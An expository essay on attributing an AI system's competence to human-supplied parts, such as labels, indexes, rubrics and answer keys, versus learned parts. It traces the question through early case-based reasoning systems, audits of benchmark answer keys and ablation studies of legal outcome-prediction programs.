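# Where an AI system's competence lives when people supply the labels: how to attribute successes and failures

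## What people supply and what the system learns

People who build an AI system choose the categories, label the examples, write principles for it to follow and set the test. The system learns the rest from data or, in older designs, follows rules that people wrote. When it does well or badly, it is often unclear which of these contributions deserves the credit or the blame. Attribution, the work of finding out, matters to anyone who has to repair the system, decide whether to trust it with new work, or answer for harm it did.

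Attribution usually concerns competence, the ability to do a kind of task well across cases, including new ones. A single good answer is much weaker evidence that the system is competent, because a person may have supplied that exact answer.

The problem is old. Roger Schank took the title of *Where's the AI?* (1991) from a question that certain audiences kept asking when his laboratory at Northwestern University showed them its educational programs. The question puzzled him at first because he considered all of the laboratory's work AI.

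### Schank's answer

Schank found four assumptions behind the question. Some people take AI to be a magic bullet, a technique so clever that it makes a machine intelligent without anyone writing down its knowledge. Others look for an inference engine, the component of an expert system that applies its rules. A third group holds what Schank called the "gee whiz" view, that AI is whatever no machine has done before, so chess programs and optical character readers stopped being AI once they worked. Schank's own long-term view was the fourth, that AI means a machine that learns, and he wrote that nobody had yet produced any AI by that standard.

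Schank was most critical of the inference engine. In an expert system, "knowledge engineers" find out what specialists know and write it as rules, and the engine only checks whether those rules lead to a conclusion. Venture capitalists wanted a product they could sell many times over, so companies sold the engine in a "shell" with programming tools and left customers to write the rules. Schank says customers could build very little of any complexity this way, because the shell came without the expertise. In his view, the AI had been in the designers' work of understanding a field and representing what mattered in it.

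He also put it "in the size". SHRDLU, a famous language program by Terry Winograd, worked on 31 examples, and Schank pointed out that a programmer could get the same behaviour in a day by matching 31 strings with 31 responses. What made people call SHRDLU AI was the belief that its method would work on a 32nd sentence, and on the thousandth. (Schank doubted that it would.)

Schank had learned from his own laboratory's programs what it takes to scale a system up. FRUMP, from the late 1970s, skimmed newswire stories and summarised them. It relied on "sketchy scripts", hand-written outlines of what usually happens in events such as an earthquake or a meeting between two governments. Schank reports that it worked in roughly fifty domains and succeeded on about 75% of the stories in them.

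Gerald DeJong built FRUMP for his thesis, *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (1979), which gives a lower number for the one day it documents in full. On 5 April 1979 the program ran for 24 hours and received 368 items from the wire, of which 121 were news stories that a script could in principle handle. FRUMP had the right script for 29 of these and processed 11 correctly, or 38%. DeJong thought this was a poor day for the program. By his usual figures, about half of the wire's stories suit a script, FRUMP has the script for close to 30% of those, and it gets about a tenth of the whole wire right. Its usual success rate is therefore about two thirds of the stories for which it has a script, close to what Schank remembered.

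DeJong also traced 24 errors to their causes. Eleven came from a word missing from the dictionary and nine from a missing script, so twenty came from something nobody had typed in yet. He showed this directly for a couple of stories. One reported that Arab states had pledged money to Idi Amin, the president of Uganda, for his war with Tanzania. The dictionary lacked "pledged", and FRUMP's summary was that Amin had sent troops into Tanzania. Somebody then added the word, the only change DeJong mentions, and when the story was run again the summary was that Arab nations were giving Amin aid.

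DeJong estimated from his error counts that fixing the vocabulary problems would double the number of correct stories. Schank, however, recalls that when a Defense Department sponsor wanted to use FRUMP for a particular task, the laboratory hired people to code domain knowledge into it, and after a year its robustness "had only improved slightly". The two accounts may concern different stories, and Schank gives no measurements. Still, they suggest caution about diagnosing errors one at a time. A missing word may hide a missing script, which may hide a problem with syntax, and each fault appears only after the previous one is repaired.

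ATRANS, which read messages about international money transfers, was the program from this line of work that banks did use. *ATRANS Automatic Processing of Money Transfer Messages* (Lytinen and Gershman, 1986) describes it. Schank called it a FRUMP for a single, very narrow domain. Making it work took about thirty person-years beyond the work on its predecessors. Much of that time went into details such as the abbreviations of bank names, and its programmers, too, asked where the AI was.

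Thirty person-years measures effort rather than contribution, though, so we can't infer from it how much worse ATRANS would have been with half the abbreviations. DeJong's reruns are small, but they come closer to an attribution because they compare two versions of the same program.

### Cases and their indexes

Schank's own hopes lay with case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by finding a similar stored case and adapting or arguing from it. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, broke the process into four steps that became the standard description:

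1. Retrieve the stored case or cases most like the new problem.
2. Reuse the old solution, changing it where the two problems differ.
3. Revise the result if it fails when someone tries it out.
4. Retain whatever is worth keeping as a new case.

In their example, a patient reminds a physician of another he treated two weeks earlier, and he uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment. They add that important symptoms should prompt the reminder, not something irrelevant such as hair colour.

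Most of the difficulty lies in indexing the cases. A computer finds a stored case through an index, a description attached to the case so that it turns up when it is relevant. The indexing problem is to decide which descriptions to attach and how to arrange them for searching. Indexing every feature of every case avoids that decision, but then hair colour counts as much as fever. To do better, somebody has to know which features matter in the field, so Aamodt and Plaza class indexing as a problem of acquiring knowledge. In legal systems, for instance, the indexes are often factors, which are named patterns of fact that favour one side.

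The program can take over part of this work, so even an index can be partly supplied by people and partly learned. PATDEX, a system for technical diagnosis, kept a table of how relevant each feature was to each diagnosis and adjusted the weights after every success or failure.

At the other extreme, Schank, Ferguson and colleagues (1991) built ASK TOM to let beginners consult an expert on trust banking without having him in the room. They interviewed the expert, cut nine hours of video into about 200 clips of one to four minutes each, and linked the clips into a network. A user starts from a diagram of the industry, picks a theme, and reaches a clip, which has eight kinds of link to other clips: background, results, examples, context, warnings, opportunities, alternatives and indicators.

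Schank and colleagues say that ASK TOM "contains only a trivial algorithm". The software represented what the expert said in a clip only through the clip's links. Users had to navigate the network and adapt the advice to their own problem. The team deliberately used vague labels, since a human reader would fill in the meaning.

The hard part was making the links. Several team members had to absorb the whole collection, and one of their most productive methods was to take a clip, go through the eight link types in turn, and see what other clips came to mind. The software then replayed the connections people had already made. The finished prototype held 26 clips, the capacity of one video disc, and the paper reports no trial with users. The design is still a clear example of a system that could be useful with almost no competence of its own, because the expert supplied the advice, the indexers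 decided which clips were relevant to each other, and the user supplied the judgement.

This division of labour was common. *CBR in Context* (1996) notes that many case-based systems, including many of the successful applications, dropped the adaptation step and proposed old cases to a person.

### Four places for the same knowledge

ASK TOM is easy to analyze because nearly all its knowledge is in the index. Most systems distribute their knowledge more widely. The field usually describes this distribution using the four containers that Michael Richter distinguished in *The Knowledge Contained in Similarity Measures* (1995). Bergmann and Schaaf's *Structural Case-Based Reasoning and Ontology-Based Knowledge Management* illustrates them with a company's collection of reports on faulty computer hardware.

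The vocabulary is the set of terms for describing a case, such as component type, manufacturer and read speed. The similarity measure defines how alike two descriptions are. In this example, a CD writer is more similar to a CD-ROM drive than to a hard disk. The case base is the collection of fault reports. Adaptation knowledge, which Richter calls solution transformation, turns the remedy for an old fault into a remedy for the new one.

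In principle, any one of the four could carry all the knowledge:

- If the case base holds every possible case, the program only has to look up the exact match.
- If the similarity measure gives 1 when two problems belong to the same class and 0 otherwise, one stored case per class is enough.
- If the adaptation step can solve any problem by itself, it hardly matters which case the program retrieves.
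- If the vocabulary includes a term that already names the right answer, the other three have nothing left to do.

Real systems lie between these extremes, and Bergmann and Schaaf note that nobody would build a system at one of them. Designers can move knowledge from one container to another, which *Case-based reasoning foundations* (Richter and Aamodt, 2006) treats as the main point of the idea. The paper also observes that the case base is special because people can fill it without understanding the cases.

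Knowing where a piece of knowledge is stored reveals little about who put it there or whether the system could manage without it, since the same information may also be stored elsewhere. This complicates attribution.

Mario Lenz's *Knowledge Sources for Textual CBR Applications* (1998) describes an early attempt to deal with this. His project helped Siemens hotline staff find documents about automation equipment. He divided the system's knowledge into seven layers and recorded where each came from. The keyword list came from word statistics and linguistic tools, the product phrases from people reading catalogues, the glossary from both catalogues and Siemens staff, and the division of the domain into areas from discussions with those staff. He then ran an ablation, removing the layers one at a time from the top and checking whether the system still found the right document for reworded versions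 of existing questions. Retrieval got worse as he removed layers, though only slightly when he removed the top one, which extracted structured facts from free text.

Lenz's combination of a list of origins and a set of removals is still a good model. Its weakness is that the layers are removed in a fixed order, so each layer's effect is measured only after the layers above it are gone. If two layers overlap, the one removed first will look dispensable.

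### An inventory for a language model

The first task with a present-day system is the same as Lenz's, which was to list the parts and find out where each came from. A language model learns in two stages. In pretraining, it learns from a large body of text. Post-training then trains it further towards desired behaviour, and this stage uses most of what people write specifically for the model. Post-training can teach a new skill or bring out an ability the model already has, which is called elicitation.

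| Part | What it is | What to find out about its origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The body of text the model first learns from | Who collected and filtered it, and how much of it earlier models wrote |
| Choice of categories | The list of classes or qualities that a label may name | Who drew up the list, and whether a model proposed it |
| Example labels | A category, score or preference attached to an example | Whether a person, a model, or a model plus a human checker produced them |
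| Constitution | A written set of principles used to produce or judge training data | Who wrote it, and which model applied it to the data |
| Rubric | A list of weighted criteria for judging an answer to one prompt | Who wrote the criteria, and who set the weights |
| Grader | The model or person that decides whether an answer meets each criterion | Which model and version, or which people, and under what instructions |
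| Test set | Questions together with an answer key, the labels against which people test the system | Who wrote the questions, who wrote the key, and whether either shares a source with the training data |

Some rows have a counterpart among Richter's containers. The choice of categories is a vocabulary, and pretraining text resembles a case base in that people can add it without understanding or even reading it. But a case-based system keeps its cases and similarity measure separate, so an engineer can inspect either one. Training combines the text, the labels and the effects of the constitution and rubric into a single set of weights. Only the test set, and the grader when it is used to score the finished model, remain separate. The inventory therefore has to come from the builders' records, and may be impossible to reconstruct if nobody kept them.

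The row for example labels needs the most care because "human labels" now covers very different things. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), on sorting software vulnerabilities by method of attack, says that language models are increasingly used in place of human annotators. According to *DALL* (2026), which presents a labelling tool, the remaining human annotators increasingly check or correct a model's labels instead of writing their own. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept what the machine proposes. A checker who approves everything contributes little to the labels.

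People can check a model's labels thoroughly. For *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a language model proposed tags for 257 research papers, and human reviewers compared every tag with the source text, looked for concerns the model had missed, and documented each correction with its reason. Their workflow came from a tool that can store the model's original label alongside the human correction. Both versions are worth keeping, because anyone can then count how many labels the reviewers changed and train on each set to see whether the changes mattered.

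At the far end, nobody labels by hand. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a project in which three language models voted on whether texts showed media bias, producing 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on these labels matched classifiers trained on human ones. People still contributed, because someone chose media bias as the category and the three models had learned what the words mean from human writing. These contributions belong to earlier rows of the inventory, where they are harder to see. Errors can also originate in these earlier stages. *Beyond Human Annotation* (2026), a survey of machine-made training data for document processing, lists amplification of the labelling model's biases among the main risks, along with the cost of verifying complicated labels.

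### Attribution as a comparison

An inventory shows what went into a system, but not how much each part matters. A swap test measures this by replacing one part, such as the human labels, with a chosen alternative, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the system's behaviour before and after. Lenz's ablation is the special case in which the part is removed and not replaced. Data attribution estimates how removing, reweighting or altering particular training examples would change the model's behaviour.

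The "by what" is easy to leave out, but the result can depend entirely on it. Richter's slides contain a small problem that can be restated in terms of a stairwell lamp with one switch at the top and one at the bottom. The lamp is off when both switches are in the same position and on when they differ. A program has stored two past cases: with both switches down the lamp was off, and with only the top one up it was on. It predicts the lamp's state from whichever stored case matches the new situation on more switches.

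The program gets the two stored situations right and the other two wrong. With both switches up, for example, the nearer stored case is the one with the top switch up, so the program predicts that the lamp is on. Giving one switch more weight than the other doesn't help. When a person adds a third attribute, "do the switches match?", to every description and gives it a large weight, the program gets all four right.

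The measured contribution of the person's attribute depends on what replaces it. Removing the attribute without replacing it lowers the score from four out of four to two, which makes the attribute worth half of the performance. Replacing it with the two missing observations keeps the score at four, which makes the attribute worth nothing. Both results are correct, because the first comparison tests whether this program could do without the attribute as it stands, and the second tests whether more data could have done the same job. The amount of data needed also matters. With twenty switches instead of two, and a lamp that changes state whenever anyone flips one of them, a full table of observations would have about a million cases, while a single well-chosen attribute, whether the number of raised switches is odd or even, would still be enough.

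The person filling in the third attribute could also cheat by looking at the lamp instead of the switches. The score would still be perfect, but the attribute would be a copy of the answer. This is leakage, where information reaches the output through a labelled channel without being part of the label's stated meaning. A swap test that only removes the attribute can't distinguish this from the case where the person looks at the switches.

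In practice, replacing human labels with model labels usually changes other things too. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) compares the two kinds of label in training two text-matching models for accounting regulations. On regulations that also occurred in the training data, the matching models scored 6.2 and 7.8 with human labels and 4.7 and 5.7 with model labels. On unseen regulations, which the benchmark scores by a more lenient measure, they scored 36.0 and 32.0 with human labels and 40.0 and 48.0 with model labels. All the confidence intervals overlap, so even the direction of these differences is uncertain. The training sets also differed in size and selection. There were 1,616 human-labelled pairs and 4,930 model-labelled ones, and the second set contained only pairs on which three language models all agreed. Any real difference might come from who did the labelling, from having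 three times as much data, or from leaving out the pairs that the language models disagreed about. Isolating the effect of who did the labelling would require having the language models label the same 1,616 pairs as the people, keeping every label, and training again.

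## Checking the answer key before blaming the system

A swap test compares two scores, each produced by marking answers against an answer key. Mistakes in the key affect every comparison that uses it. Checking the key takes little work because it requires no retraining, so it makes sense to do this before asking what a system failed to learn.

A wrong key can turn a correct answer into a failure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, and its key is a set of hidden tests that a model's fix has to pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name appears nowhere in the task description, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

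A flawed answer key can also make a system look more capable than it is. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling roughly which release of the software had introduced it. A system can also raise its score by repeating the labellers' mistakes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) that agreed with 78% of the labels the audit had identified as wrong, against 38% for its peers. It had probably seen the test data, or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

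### Relabelling a sample

The basic check has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of test items, including items the system got right.
2. Ask several qualified people to label them without seeing the key, the system's answers or each other's labels.
3. Measure how well they agree before they discuss anything.
4. Have them or another expert settle the disagreements, and record the items that nobody can settle.
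5. Rescore every system in the comparison against the new labels.

For the third step, the percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who both say "no" nearly all the time will often agree whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is defined as kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

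Suppose two reviewers label 100 comments as abusive or not:

| | Second reviewer: abusive | Second reviewer: not abusive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: abusive | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| First reviewer: not abusive | 6 | 85 | 91 |
| Total | 11 | 89 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. By chance they would both say "abusive" 0.09 × 0.11 of the time and both say "not abusive" 0.91 × 0.89 of the time, so *p*ₑ is about 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.45. If each reviewer had called half the comments abusive and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

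Agreement scores don't show why reviewers disagreed, so it helps to read the disagreements as well as count them. In the audit for *MIRROR* (2026), 84.1% agreement on one set of items corresponded to a kappa of 0.743, but every disagreement came from software misreading a model's response, and none from a wrong label. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), on Icelandic tests, reports a low agreement score for one test, although its three annotators found no valid item in the sample and disagreed only about how bad the items were. A high kappa can also mislead, because reviewers who learned the same mistake will agree on it.

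### Ten older test sets

The best-known study of test labels predates current language models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They used a trained model's predictions to flag items whose labels looked doubtful. For most collections, they then showed every flagged item to five online workers, and for the two largest they showed a sample. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers confirmed it.

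About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the doodles of QuickDraw. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had 2,916 identified errors among 50,000 images.

Correcting ImageNet's labels left the ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, but the ranking changed drastically on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. With the corrected labels, NASNet-large fell from first to 29th on those images, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that bigger models had learned systematic labelling mistakes, though they leave the cause open.

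Some of this reversal comes from how the images were scored and selected. A model that matches an image's original label can't also match the corrected one. The images also entered the set because workers preferred a ResNet-50's prediction, which may favour the smaller ResNet-18. The result still matters for anyone with messier data than ImageNet. These images made up 2.9% of the test, and by the study's estimate ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if they made up around 9%.

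### Audits of tests for language models

More recent tests have also turned out to contain many errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, were faulty, including 57% of those in the virology section. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of Arabic tests that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items, ranging from 0.6% to 18.2% per test. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many questions are faulty in the subject where a system supposedly failed.

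Very hard tests have had worse answer keys. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced 2,500 expert-level questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, and their own checks put expert disagreement at 15.4% overall. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole set in *HLE-Verified*, using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own experts. Two teams worked on the repairs independently, and the experts then chose a version. They accepted 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 undecided.

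This doesn't mean that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong, because some revisions changed only the worked explanation, which isn't scored, and some undecided items may be fine. The effect on scores was still large, with the models gaining 7 to 10 points on average and GPT-5.2 rising from 33.4% to 43.3%. The models' ranking stayed the same.

FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, shows that checking a test can reveal many more errors than were previously known. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. A later notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, from May 2026, reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. By June, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*,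 Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the collection.

A test can still contain faulty tasks after experts have screened it. Three experts had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks, which amounts to at least 16% of the full test. OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the test. A parallel review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% broken.

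As models improve, faulty items make up a growing share of their remaining failures. If 5% of an answer key is wrong, a system that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and all of its apparent failures are errors in the key.

### What kind of fault it is

An auditor who finds a bad label still has to decide what it means for the claimed failure. That depends on whether the labeller made a mistake, the question has several defensible answers, or the categories don't fit.

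A slip in the answer key has a definite correction. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was what share of the draft gets accepted if both models are the same. The key gave the answer as less than 1, because of small numerical differences in hardware, but in theory the answer is exactly 1. A model that answered "1" had not failed, and the remedy is to fix the label and rescore.

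Other questions have no single right answer. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) found errors in 13.4% of the keys for Web Questions, mainly because several answers were acceptable or the right answer had changed over time, compared with 0.1% for the reasoning test BBH. The error rate for such questions also depends on how errors are counted. In the health-related part of Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues found about 18% disagreement, which rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used three language models to check human preferences between pairs of answers. One model confirmed 191 errors, at least two agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. A fair key lists every defensible answer, and the system has failed only if its answer is not on that list.

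When a test's categories don't fit the world, changing individual labels won't help. ImageNet has two classes named "maillot", so a system can recognise the garment and still lose the point. MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, includes cases where the right response is to give no answer, although the key supplies one. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an automated audit that flagged 26.6% of MedCalc's 1,047 test labels as likely errors, and proposes adding "not available" as a valid answer. Until someone redraws the categories, we can infer almost nothing about a system's competence from a low score on such items, because the score reflects how people designed the test.

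### How far the score can be off

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of 100 questions, each with exactly one right answer, but five entries in the answer key are wrong. At best, the model answered all five of those questions correctly and was marked wrong on each, so its true accuracy is 95%. At worst, it gave the same wrong answer as the key on all five and was marked right, so its true accuracy is 85%.

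If the model's mistakes are independent of the key's, its true accuracy is near the top of this range. With four answer choices and wrong answers spread evenly, the model would rarely make the same mistake as the key, and its true accuracy would be about 94.6%. A model that learned the same labellers' mistakes from its training data could be near the bottom. So two models that both score 90% could differ by up to ten points in true accuracy, and a lead of two or three points on this test might not mean that the leading model is more accurate.

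### The trouble with checking only the disputed items

Experts are expensive, so auditors often relabel only the questions on which the model and the key disagree. But this can only raise the model's score. Each error they find in the key turns a failure into a success or removes a failure from the count, while mistakes that the model and the key share still count as successes.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this could matter. Physicists sorted apparent failures on six tests into errors by the model, errors by the grader and errors in the test itself. On four of the tests, they checked only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and dropped the faulty ones. For the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the corrected set had 116 of the original 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.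 But removing any 86 questions with a score of zero would raise 47.3% to about 82%. The physicists may well have been right about every question they dropped, but the corrected score is still likely to be too high because they did not check the questions the model passed.

Their result on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is more convincing because they also audited questions the system had answered correctly. They repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped only one, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

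The remedy is to sample some of the items on which the model and the key agree. In the 90% example, suppose experts relabel all ten disputed questions and side with the model on three. That takes the score to 93%. They then relabel a random 45 of the 90 agreed questions and find one where both the key and the model are wrong. Scaled up, that suggests two such questions among the 90, so the estimate falls to 91%. (One error in 45 is compatible with a true rate of anything up to about 12%, so a larger sample would be better.)

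Several audits have included such a sample, and their results differ. Experts working with Northcutt and colleagues reviewed 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the algorithm had not flagged and found problems with the labels of 16%, which raised the estimate for the whole collection from 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of the photographs with problems, two labels both applied. For *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged 612 medical answer keys, including 60 from questions that all twelve tested models had answered correctly, without knowing which ones those were. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, re-examined every flag. Of the flags, 125 stood, and none were for those 60 questions. This is reassuring, though a model doing the audit may miss the same errors as the models that took the test.

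Agreement among models is a good way to find some errors in an answer key, but it misses many others. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran twelve models on 5,406 MMLU questions, and in 69 cases all twelve gave the same answer against the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the key was wrong in all 63 cases the researchers could resolve. But this check would have missed 51 of 85 errors that human experts had already found.

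*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), a paper on turning questions into database queries, has the most careful design. Human auditors worked blind on both flagged and unflagged reference queries, under a decision rule fixed before labelling began. Under that rule, the claim that the flags marked defects would be withdrawn if the defect rate was less than 10 percentage points higher among flagged queries than among unflagged ones. Weighting the two groups' defect rates by group size gave an estimated defect rate of 17.5% across the 508 reference queries.

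## Replacing human labels and measuring the loss

With a trustworthy answer key, an investigator can replace parts of a system and score the result. Legal case-based reasoning is an unusually full example. A small group of researchers built programs that argued about lawsuits using labels people had assigned, and later built another program to assign the labels. Courts had already decided the lawsuits, so the answer key didn't depend on the researchers' opinions.

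### From dimensions to factors

Edwina Rissland and her student Kevin Ashley built HYPO in the 1980s to generate arguments in trade secret cases under US law. A company that sues over a stolen secret has to show that the information was valuable, that it tried to keep the information secret, and that the defendant got or used it wrongfully.

A program can't judge which lawsuits are alike from their everyday facts. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* mentions a line of cases in which a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn all counted as similar to a car, because each was dangerous but didn't look it. HYPO therefore compared its 33 cases along 13 dimensions, which are legally relevant aspects of a case that can favour either side to varying degrees. One dimension was the number of outsiders the plaintiff had told. Another graded the plaintiff's security measures on an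 eight-point scale. The program used the recorded facts to work out which dimensions applied to a case and where the case fell on each.

CATO, which Ashley later developed with Vincent Aleven to teach law students how to argue from precedent, instead used 26 factors, 13 for each side, and had 148 cases. A factor is either present or absent and always favours the same side. "Unique-Product", for instance, helps the plaintiff, and "Info-Reverse-Engineerable" helps the defendant.

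This simplification moved a decision from the program to a person. As Bench-Capon points out, in CATO only the analyst sees the facts. The analyst reads the court's opinion, decides whether the security measures were good enough to count in the plaintiff's favour, and gives the program a list of factors. In terms of Richter's containers, some of what HYPO computed is now in the case descriptions.

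### Arguing in three steps

HYPO and CATO both argue in three steps. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, illustrates them with three short cases:

| Case | Winner | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Plaintiff | Security measures, deception | Told outsiders, available elsewhere |
| NoMeasures | Defendant | Bribed an employee | Told outsiders, available elsewhere |
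| Bribed | Undecided | Security measures, bribed an employee | Told outsiders, can be reverse-engineered |

1. The plaintiff in Bribed cites Deceived, which a plaintiff won and which shares two factors with the new case.
2. The defendant distinguishes Deceived. That case involved deception, which Bribed does not, and the information in Bribed can be reverse-engineered. The defendant also cites NoMeasures, which shares two factors with Bribed as well.
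3. The plaintiff replies that bribery is as improper as deception, that the plaintiff in Deceived won although the information was available elsewhere, and that the plaintiff in NoMeasures took no security measures.

CATO can find the shared and missing factors just by comparing lists. To recognize that bribery can stand in for deception, it also needs a hierarchy that places both under "questionable means". So human knowledge enters the argument through the hierarchy as well as the factors.

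### How Issue-Based Prediction works

Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus adapted the method of CATO, a teaching program, to predict who would win, and called the result Issue-Based Prediction (IBP). IBP starts from a legal model taken from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law. Under this model, the plaintiff has to show that the information was a trade secret, which requires both value and efforts at secrecy, and that it was misappropriated, either through improper means or through use in breach of a confidential relationship.

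*Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to an open-source version, gives the procedure, which comes down to six steps:

1. Sort the case's factors by the issue they bear on.
2. If an issue has no factors, use the default winner that an expert has set for it, or abstain if there is no default.
3. If all the factors on an issue favour one side, that side wins the issue.
4. If the factors conflict, find past cases with the same factors. If one side won them all, it wins the issue. If the results are split, set aside any defendant's win that lacks an especially powerful "knock-out" factor present in the new case. The plaintiff wins the issue only if no defendant's win remains.
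5. If there are no such cases, drop the plaintiff's factors one at a time and search again. Predict for the plaintiff if every search favours the plaintiff, and otherwise abstain.
6. Combine the results using the legal model.

*Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, a dispute over the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade, shows how much can depend on one label. Analysts labeled the case with five factors. Three favored Mason, who ran a restaurant: he had taken security measures, nobody else sold the drink, and the distillery's representative had thought the recipe was a secret formula. The other two favored the distillery: Mason had told the representative part of the recipe, and experts claimed the drink would be easy to copy.

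Mason wins the secrecy issue because the only factor on it is his security measures. On value, the drink's uniqueness favours Mason but the ease of copying it favours the distillery, so IBP looks for precedents, as it does for the confidential relationship. No factor bears on whether the distillery used the recipe, so IBP applies its default, which favours the plaintiff. Mason won the real case.

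Suppose the analyst had overlooked that nobody else sold the drink. The only factor left on value is then the ease of copying, which favours the distillery. By the guide's rules, the recipe is no longer a trade secret and Mason loses, whatever the precedents say about the other issues. (The original IBP had some protection against this, because it ignored an issue if only weak factors bore on it.)

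### Changing the reasoner, then the labeller

Ashley and Brüninghaus tested IBP by predicting each case from all the others. Bench-Capon gives slightly different results in his text and his table. The text gives 91.8% accuracy on 184 cases. The table has 170 correct predictions, 15 errors and one abstention, which is 91.4% accuracy on 186 cases. The table is probably right, because the guide also has 186 cases.

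Other programs used the same human-assigned factors. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, learns from past cases how much each factor shifts the odds and treats the factors as independent. It got 161 of the 186 cases right, or 86.6%. Replacing IBP with Naive Bayes lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points.

This difference is only nine cases, and how much it means depends on whether the two programs failed on the same cases. If Naive Bayes missed every case that IBP missed and nine more, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided about once in 250 tries. If they failed on entirely different cases, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

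Brüninghaus and Ashley built SMILE, which assigns factors from text, to replace the human labeller. *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases* (1999) explains that court opinions ran from two to twenty pages and that indexing them by hand was slow and expensive. Their first attempt used standard learning methods that treated a whole opinion as an unordered collection of words. For most factors, these methods couldn't reliably separate cases that had the factor from cases that didn't.

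SMILE learned from single sentences instead. The researchers took short summaries of the cases, known as squibs, and marked every sentence that was evidence for a factor. The 2,200 sentences from about 120 cases included only 50 to 100 positive examples per factor. A learning program then looked for simple rules in these sentences, such as that a sentence with both "unique" and "product" indicates Unique-Product. A legal thesaurus with about 20,000 sets of synonyms helped with some factors but not others.

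The opinion in Mason's case shows why the task was hard. The evidence for Unique-Product is the statement that one "could not order" the drink anywhere else. A program that discards common words such as "not" would lose the statement's meaning.

Brüninghaus and Ashley (2006), in *Progress in Textual Case-Based Reasoning*, later improved SMILE by replacing names in the text with roles such as "plaintiff" and by adding grammatical analysis. Both changes made the assigned factors more accurate. Even so, Ashley and Brüninghaus (2009), in *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes*, call IBP's own results "quite strong" and SMILE's "much weaker", and credit the combination with "some success". Bench-Capon puts the combination's accuracy close to 70%.

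| Who assigns the factors | IBP predicts | Naive Bayes predicts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.4% | 86.6% |
| SMILE | About 70% | No figure in Bench-Capon's account |

Replacing the people with SMILE cost about 21 points, more than four times as much as replacing IBP with Naive Bayes.

How serious a 21-point loss is depends on what a program could score without reading the cases. If plaintiffs had won 60% of them (an assumed figure), a program that always predicted a win for the plaintiff would score 60%. IBP would then be 31 points above this baseline with human labels and only 10 points above it with SMILE's labels, so replacing the human labels would have removed about two thirds of IBP's advantage over the baseline.

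### Dividing the credit

Changing one part at a time has the same weakness as Lenz's ablation, because a part's measured effect can depend on which other parts are in place. The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added.

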